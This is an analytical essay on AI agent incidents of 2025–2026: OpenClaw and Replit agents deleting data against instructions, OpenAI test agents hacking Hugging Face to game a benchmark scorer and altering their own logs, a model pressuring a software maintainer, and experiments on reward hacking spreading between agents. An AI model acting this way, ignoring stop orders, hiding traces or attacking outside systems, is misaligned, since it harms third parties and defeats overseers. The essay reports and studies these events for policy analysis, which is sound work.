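Hobbyists, criminals and AI companies' own research teams ran the agents in most of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026. None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone. They count as serious here because agents attacked other people's systems, or exposed or destroyed private data.

### OpenClaw and accidental deletions

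The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free AI agent, in November 2025. It runs on its user's computer and can act without waiting for instructions. It can manage email, run programs, browse the web and send messages through chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) pointed out that it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Anyone who uses it that way is almost by definition a permissive deployer.

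These users also adopted OpenClaw early. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quoted security specialists who expected companies to adopt it much more slowly than hobbyists. One thought this was good because everyone would learn a lot before any large company tried it. The number of users is hard to estimate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but one person can register many.

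Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages, and send messages in the owner's name. This is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed, because O'Reilly counted open panels rather than thefts.

Some of the people affected never chose to install OpenClaw. In early 2026 an attacker tampered with an update to Cline, a coding assistant, and the update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers with full access to the system. Slow adoption gives little protection when attackers can install agents on other people's computers.

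Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, lost control of an OpenClaw agent in late February. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and kept going when she ordered it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Given her job, inexperience is a poor explanation. The damage was limited to her inbox.

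Coding agents have destroyed data too. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out Replit's agent, reported that it had deleted his project's live database, with records on more than a thousand executives, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him he could not recover the data, but he did. Lemkin had been permissive partly because Replit's product let the agent reach live data. The company promised afterwards to keep test databases separate from live ones.

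### Criminals and spies

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic detected the campaign that September, closed the accounts and warned the victims. The agent's errors also hindered the campaign, since it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

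A less skilled attacker reached far more victims. According to Krebs on Security, Amazon's cloud division reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking hacker with limited technical ability had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The hacker gave up on well-defended networks and moved to easier ones, so ordinary security precautions limited the damage only for organisations that had taken them. This is weaker evidence about agents than the spying case, because the hacker used AI largely to plan the attacks and build the tools.

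Calling these attackers permissive deployers would be a stretch, because the harm was the purpose.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

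OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and the agents seem to have spent most of their effort on these, since 93% of the tasks on the board came from the hardest 22%.

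The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it as the test intended, but still had to get the scorer to accept those answers as honest. Some of the agents also altered the records of their own actions.

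The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the accounts of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets.

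The damage could easily have spread further, because millions of developers download models and data from Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Its AI-based monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords.

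Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Other companies' safeguards had hindered the victim's investigation, while the deployer of the attacking agents had switched off its own safeguards.

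OpenAI was also lucky that the agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Few hospitals could have caught the attack over a weekend.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put the company's own disclosures in order:

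- **26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Nobody stopped the test.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. They decided that the test could go on.
- **5 July:** another alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the test on 7 July.
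- **10 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, after another alert, that its own agents were the attackers. It shut down the research models on 23 July, but six days later it found one copy still running.

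OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is fairly strong evidence that the tools for noticing the problem existed and that the failure lay in how people handled the alerts. But an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that related incidents had been happening internally for a while and that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated models.

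Nguyen and colleagues also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings look bad, but by themselves they do not show why OpenAI fired the researchers, or that acting on their concerns would have prevented the attack.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

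The institute later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often identified the scenario as a test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks if some of them attacked less because they recognised the test.

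*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) lists a third major incident alongside this one and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In late May they began making some edits under a name that looked almost identical to the administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | Use of such agents at the time | Harm | What limited it |
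|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database deletion, July 2025 | A software investor, using Replit | Popular with programmers | One project's live data | He recovered it |
| Spying campaign, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Popular with programmers | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Anthropic closed the accounts; the agent made errors |
| FortiGate attacks, early 2026 | Russian-speaking hacker | Widely available AI services | Over 600 devices in at least 55 countries | Basic security at better-defended targets |
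| Exposed OpenClaw installations, early 2026 | Mostly hobbyists | Spreading fast among enthusiasts, rare in companies | Passwords and messages open to strangers | Unclear; thefts may have gone unnoticed |
| Inbox deletion, February 2026 | A safety director at Meta | As above | One person's email | She reached the computer in time to stop it |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI | Main model had no outside users | Hugging Face, two other account holders and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face's monitoring and repairs |
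| Attack on a software project, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | A test set-up with safeguards off | None, according to the institute | Unclear |

### Was it a permissive minority?

The phrase fits OpenClaw's users well, and many of them skipped even basic precautions such as running it in an isolated environment.

It fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI was careless, but not obviously more careless than its competitors. It had disabled safeguards on purpose, because a test can't show what a model can do if safeguards stop the model from doing it. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done it for years. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Booth describes an earlier case, which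 Anthropic discovered when its Mythos model emailed a researcher after gaining unauthorised access.

OpenAI, however, gave its agents more freedom than its customers could. It argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It ran its most dangerous agents with its weakest limits, before anyone outside the company could use the main model.

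A developer will always be the first to run its own new model, however slowly its customers adopt it. The critics are therefore right that slow adoption doesn't delay the first harms at this level of severity. The incident is much stronger evidence for Alexander and colleagues' argument about powerful adopters, such as AI labs, than for their argument about hasty doctors.

The attack also fits poorly with the model of adoption in which each agent has its own small chance of causing an incident, because 700 agents took part in this one attack, during one test and under one set of staff decisions. The chance of an incident depended more on the deployer than on the individual agent, so counting OpenAI's agents would have given a poor estimate of the risk.

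### What goes unreported

The known cases are not a fair sample, because most became public when a security firm, an AI company or a victim chose to publish them. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. A small firm whose agent wipes its customer list has even less reason to tell anyone.

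AI developers probably also look worse than other deployers because they keep better records. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents' activity, including their step-by-step reasoning, while a hobbyist whose agent leaks a password may never find out. These seven cases don't show that developers cause most of the harm.

Unreported incidents could only move the date of the first harm earlier, so they can't support the claim that slow adoption delayed it. They also make the total harm larger, by an amount that nobody can estimate.

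### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply

Kapoor and Narayanan call their essay of 14 September 2026 their most substantial writing on safety since the original. They had already argued that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. Now they had to address agents that did harm without any attacker or adoption.

They admit that they neglected the risks of development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. As a result, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

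These concessions undo much of the reconstructed argument for a delay. If harm can arise during testing, it can come before release. If companies skip basic precautions, nobody is making systems prove themselves on minor jobs first. And if an agent's hacking skill can advance well ahead of its other abilities, the agent may be dangerous while it is still too unreliable for most firms to want. Kapoor and Narayanan do not withdraw their forecast that economic change will be slow, and the incidents are not evidence against it.

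They agree with cybersecurity specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that the incidents were mainly security failures. They say existing control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and the record of ignored alerts supports this. But they disagree with the specialists who think companies need only apply thirty-year-old security practices. They argue that controlling ever more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need steady investment.

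They would put that investment into research on better control methods, work to turn known methods into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies use them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear. They also see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to slow the most advanced developers. These proposals are based on the assumption that AI companies will not be careful enough unless someone makes them, whereas the original essay relied a good deal on firms' own incentives to be careful.

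They reject the view that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to identify specific risks and defend against each one. They think hacking has become urgent because agents can do it on their own, and find it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage towards attackers. They are not certain of this, but consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action. They recommend similar work on biological and military risks.

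They still defend the original framework mainly with the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the agents were "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and that the public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. They credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

Misbehaviour became public before serious harm, as the hypothesis predicts, but the public learned of the attack promptly because Hugging Face, unlike OpenAI, was good at detecting it. Agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, and nobody outside OpenAI knew. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' clumsy efforts to alter their own records, but later agents may do it better. The 2026 incidents are decent evidence that warnings come before disasters, but weak evidence that the warnings will reach anyone who acts on them.

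### Where alignment researchers disagree

Many safety researchers expect more capable agents to learn to reason covertly. That would make alignment harder, and it would make incidents like this one more common and more damaging. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to do more good than one spent on alignment.

Several people had disputed the security reading before the essay came out. The safety commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI was wrong to think its problem was "mostly prosaic". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, told Booth that companies should contain their models better, but that the world should also prepare for best practice to fall short. The anonymous OpenAI employee doubted that anyone could patch every escape route a creative AI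 might find.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security matter, and later understood it as the result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its investigation found a possible cause in one training run, where agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and some of them received rewards for it. Stronger security would contain such a model without removing this tendency.

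Others object to talk of misalignment on principle. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the incident was an ordinary failure of operational safeguards, that there is no evidence that people could not have controlled the agents, and that describing them as rogue helps the company's legal defence. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Hobbhahn disagreed because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would help settle the disagreement.

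Both sides can be right about Hugging Face, where better monitoring would have stopped the attack and a better-behaved model would not have started it. They differ more over what to do about other deployers. Control protects people only where somebody sets it up and watches it, and the law can require AI companies to do both. Alignment comes with the model wherever it runs, including on the laptop of someone who has given OpenClaw all their passwords. A company that hosts a model can build some controls into its service, as OpenAI does for the public, but it can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves. The case for alignment is therefore strongest for permissive deployers whom nobody supervises, while control is better suited to the AI companies that caused the worst known incidents.

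## Can a few deployers cause large-scale harm?

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened before most firms had adopted agents, but they did limited damage. One could still make the weaker claim that slow adoption keeps total harm small, even if it may not delay the first harm. The model gave this claim some support, because slow adoption cut the ten-year total sharply even when a permissive group caused incidents from the first day.

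That result depends on harm growing with the number of adopters. Total harm equals the number of deployers, times the number of agents each one runs, times the number of incidents per agent, times the damage per incident. Slow adoption directly limits only the number of deployers. Total harm could still be large if a few deployers ran huge numbers of agents, or if one incident could hurt many people who had never adopted agents.

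### Thousands of agents, one deployer

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), one of its internal systems produced the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 100 years of a single agent's work in under four days, yet a survey of adopters would count OpenAI as one company.

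Suppose ten labs each run 10,000 agents, and 10,000 ordinary firms each run ten. Each group then runs 100,000 agents. Halving the number of firms would nearly halve the number of adopters but cut the number of agents by only a quarter.

Large numbers of agents are not enough on their own to cause much harm, though. At the model's hazard rate, 100 years of agent work would carry only a 1% chance of an incident. Large numbers are more dangerous when agents work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as a hack that agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they worked together on goals none of them could have achieved alone.

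Few deployers can afford to run 10,000 agents for days. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guessed that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The largest groups of agents therefore belong to companies that regulators can easily identify. But individuals can run smaller jobs. For the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a single researcher at Harvard Business School ran 20,111 agents, counting an agent again each time it started a new round.

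### Victims who adopted nothing

Hugging Face did not deploy the agents that attacked it, but harm to outsiders does not by itself refute the fallback position. Pedestrians who have never bought a car die in road accidents, and the number of deaths still depends on how many cars there are.

A driver can hit only people on the same road, but an agent with internet access can try to attack any computer that is online. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository and attempted to upload malicious software to it. Programmers install code from such repositories, so the damage from a successful upload would depend on how many people downloaded it, not on how many firms were running agents.

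Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that careless adoption mostly hurts the careless country is reasonable for a misdiagnosis or a car crash. They set aside cyberattacks on foreign countries because they were discussing accidents and treated cyberattacks as misuse. The attack on Hugging Face was both an accident and a cyberattack, so neither discussion covers it.

Total harm of this kind depends more on the number of poorly defended targets than on the number of adopters. Slow adoption of AI for defence can leave more targets exposed.

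### Cheating that spreads between agents

The model assumed that one agent's incident does not make another's more likely. Vaid's experiments tested something close to this assumption. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the wrong answer it expected. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

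Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At that rate, if everyone in a team of 16 looked at one accepted cheat, about 14 more agents would cheat in the next round.

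Teams began cheating without a saboteur. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted it.

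Catching the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it, even though it was nearly always labeled "rejected".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents sent no messages, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first 11% probably started cheating on their own.

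In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate at 12%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so if the check had already accepted the cheat before the warning.

The results varied with the task and the model. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments are strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread among agents that share their work. They are weak evidence about serious harm, because all the tasks were programming problems and nobody lost anything when an agent cheated.

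The effect on total harm depends on how widely agents share their work. If agents read only the work of other agents belonging to the same deployer, the spread of cheating makes each deployer more dangerous, but total harm still rises and falls with the number of deployers. If agents from many companies use the same code repository or memory, cheating could spread between companies.

Handing the work to a new agent seems to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

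### Progress inside the labs

AI companies can use a new model on their own research before any customer can adopt it. The best evidence of how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

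Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks since October 2025 at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At the new rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

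Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

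Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more productive researchers must become for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra's estimate assumes that progress comes from better methods and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

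Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with much faster researchers would also buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, there is a stronger case for restricting the computing power that labs use for research.

On either account, this did not require customers to adopt anything. Their payments help buy the computers, so slow adoption might slow the labs a little, but investors can also supply the money.

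Faster progress in a lab does not mean that harm has occurred yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can stop a capable system from acquiring it. The AI Futures Project answers that a lab with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. METR's findings do not settle this disagreement because they concern well-defined tasks, not influence over officials.

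The essay also predicted that AI would take on a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement began. A doubled pace over a year is compatible with that. The AI Futures Project accepts that progress will be gradual in this sense but finds little comfort in it, comparing such progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

### The essay's two exceptions

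In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether a single deployer could cause a catastrophe. They name two cases, besides arms races, in which their optimism about accidents might be misplaced.

"AI as Normal Technology" considers a deployer so powerful that its failure "might take down civilization with it", in which case it would be little consolation that the company later went out of business. The paper's example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. It argues that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the risk of accidents, and that this is why it recommends resilience and decentralisation.

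Slow adoption gives some protection here, because an agent cannot control almost every device until almost everyone has given it access. The protection is weaker if a company can add an agent to a product that people already use, the way OpenAI added longer reasoning to ChatGPT.

The other case is an obscure deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself. Slow adoption would not protect against this, because the number of agents would grow without any new adopters. An agent that doubled its copies every day would have a million within three weeks, if it could find enough computers to run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the warning but worries more about people using AI to hurt other people.

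Narayanan and Kapoor treat the escaping agent as a misalignment risk, and propose the same external defences against it as against misuse. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

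The comparison is now weaker in one respect, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment. It is still unknown whether an agent could then spread by copying itself. The proposed defences do not depend on knowing who the deployer is, which is an advantage when the deployer is obscure.

The two answers are also in tension, because spreading powerful AI among more people makes a dominant deployer less likely but creates more obscure deployers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem in their discussion of policy, writing that promoting open-source AI would help if AI is normal technology but could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

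### What has kept the damage modest

The first argument for the fallback position is that an agent cannot delete files it cannot reach, so a permissive hobbyist may put only one person's files at risk. A deployer can limit the damage, however many agents it runs, by giving each one only the access its task requires, but permissive deployers are by definition the least likely to do so.

Obstacles outside the deployer's control, such as the difficulty of buying materials for a biological weapon, are more reliable because they work even against a reckless deployer. Narayanan and Kapoor also count financial controls and safety regulations among the existing layers of protection. But many of these protections cover only actions that pass through a bank, a supplier or a regulator, and stealing a password does not involve any of them.

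Large groups of agents are also easier to notice than single ones, and both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's tools raised alerts. But noticing a problem limits the damage only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI resumed its test.

The seven best-documented incidents did only modest damage, which is some reassurance about the agents of 2026, but later agents will be more capable. Seven incidents are also too few to rule out a high rate of catastrophe. Even if they were a random sample, seeing no catastrophe among them would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate of one in three.

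### Which harms does adoption cap?

Slow adoption caps total harm when the damage each deployer can cause is limited. If 1,000 deployers can each cause at most $100,000 of damage, the total cannot exceed $100 million. But if one of them could cause $10 billion of damage, having only 1,000 deployers would not keep the total low.

| Harm | What mainly sets the total | Does slow adoption cap it? |
|---|---|---|
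| An agent deletes its own deployer's data | Number of deployers and the access they give | Yes |
| Patients or clients suffer from bad AI advice | Number of people who rely on the advice | Yes |
| Job losses and growing inequality | Number of employers that reorganise work | Yes, while adoption stays low |
| A fault in a model that many firms share | Number of firms using that model | Yes, though it may not delay the fault |
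| A market crash among trading agents | Number of agents and how they interact | Only if no few firms run most of them |
| Break-ins at other organisations | Attackers' skill and the number of weak targets | Mostly no |
| An escaped agent that copies itself | Available computers and the speed of the response | No |
| Loss of control inside an AI lab | The lab's models and safeguards | No |

Slow adoption limits harm most reliably when the harm falls on the deployer or its customers. It also reliably limits economic disruption, which requires many employers to adopt agents. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about systemic harms of this kind, so on their view slow adoption limits much of the harm that matters.

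Break-ins are the hardest case to classify. A criminal with one capable agent may break into hundreds of badly protected networks and fail against the rest, as the hacker who attacked FortiGate devices did. The ordinary security of organisations that may not use AI at all then limits how many break-ins succeed.

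## What is the time bought by slow adoption worth?

In the adoption model, going slowly mostly postponed harm once use levelled off. Security, laws and agents do not improve just because time passes, so slow adoption does more than postpone harm only if people use the extra years to make agents safer or victims harder to hurt.

The value of the extra time depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through an example for an AI lab, based on the AI Futures Project's guesses about danger and speed. A regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe but limits the delay to 12 months so that a rival can't overtake the lab. The lab's final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the lab's computers worked on safety,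 that would take about 17 months, and the lab has 30. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the extra year would not be enough.

Waiting also carries risk, because existing models stay dangerous while a lab prepares the next one. Gan counts that danger month by month, so a slower pace increases the total. Similarly, the agents that permissive deployers already run keep causing incidents while other adopters hold back.

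### Learning from small failures

Permissive deployers have their accidents early, and more cautious people can learn from them. Customers who sign up with Replit in 2028 should get the protection the company promised after Lemkin's agent deleted his database, without having lost anything themselves. Slow adoption makes each lesson more valuable, since more of the eventual users arrive after it is learned. If the model starts with 1,000 agents, about 7,400 are already in use when a lesson is learned at the end of the second year in the fast case, compared with only 2,700 in the slow one.

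But somebody has to notice the failure, report it and change something, and OpenAI resumed its test after repeated alerts. People may also learn little about large failures from small ones. Nuclear accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the worst one since then did more damage than all the others put together.

### Rules written after the event

Regulators can also learn from failures. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the circuit breakers that followed the Flash Crash of 2010.

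The Flash Crash was unusually well suited to regulation after the event. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, so society could recover from the mistake. Trading also runs through a limited number of exchanges, which could install the new curbs for everyone without relying on individual traders to be careful. AI agents rarely pass through a central point where such controls could be installed, especially when they run on downloaded models. Rules written after the event also don't help the first victims, and slow adoption can only limit how many there are.

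### How slowly should society adopt?

Economists have tried to calculate how fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. Every sector then using the new technology suffers damage worth between one and five times its output, and half of those sectors can't switch back.

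Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The probability of a disaster, μ, falls according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is 0.05, so it drops from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to begin with the least harmful sectors and add others as confidence grows. Under this policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower with faster progress in this model partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

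Adoption should also start slowly. With these numbers, even the least harmful sector should switch only when the new technology's advantage in output exceeds 1.25 times μ. In the slower-growth case that takes about 18 years, when the advantage is 11% or 12% and μ is about 9%.

Firms left to themselves adopt too fast because they ignore damage to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, at different rates in different sectors if possible. Another option is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes dangerous ones wait until a set date.

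Acemoglu and Lensman's result rests on the assumption that the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. So in their model slow adoption never postpones the disaster, and only reduces the number of sectors it hits. The same assumption explains how people can learn during 18 years in which nobody uses the technology.

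Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may discover some harms only through use, which can be a reason to adopt AI faster. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a real harm during the first equals the share of potential use that goes ahead. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5. Without learning, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If full use would reveal the harm and people could then stop, it is worth using everywhere at once even when the chance is 32% (counting the second period at 90% of the first).

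If people can't stop, Gans advises those who are initially optimistic to adopt more slowly than they otherwise would, and some who are initially pessimistic to try the technology on a small scale to learn more about it.

Agents fit neither model neatly. Canceling a firm's subscription doesn't take back leaked passwords. Some faults, such as the exposed OpenClaw control panels, appeared only in use, but a test that involved no customers revealed how OpenAI's agents would behave.

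Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for learning from both time and use. A regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result, however much the firm knows privately and however strongly it is drawn to risk. Among the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible and that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and stop it from going further. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

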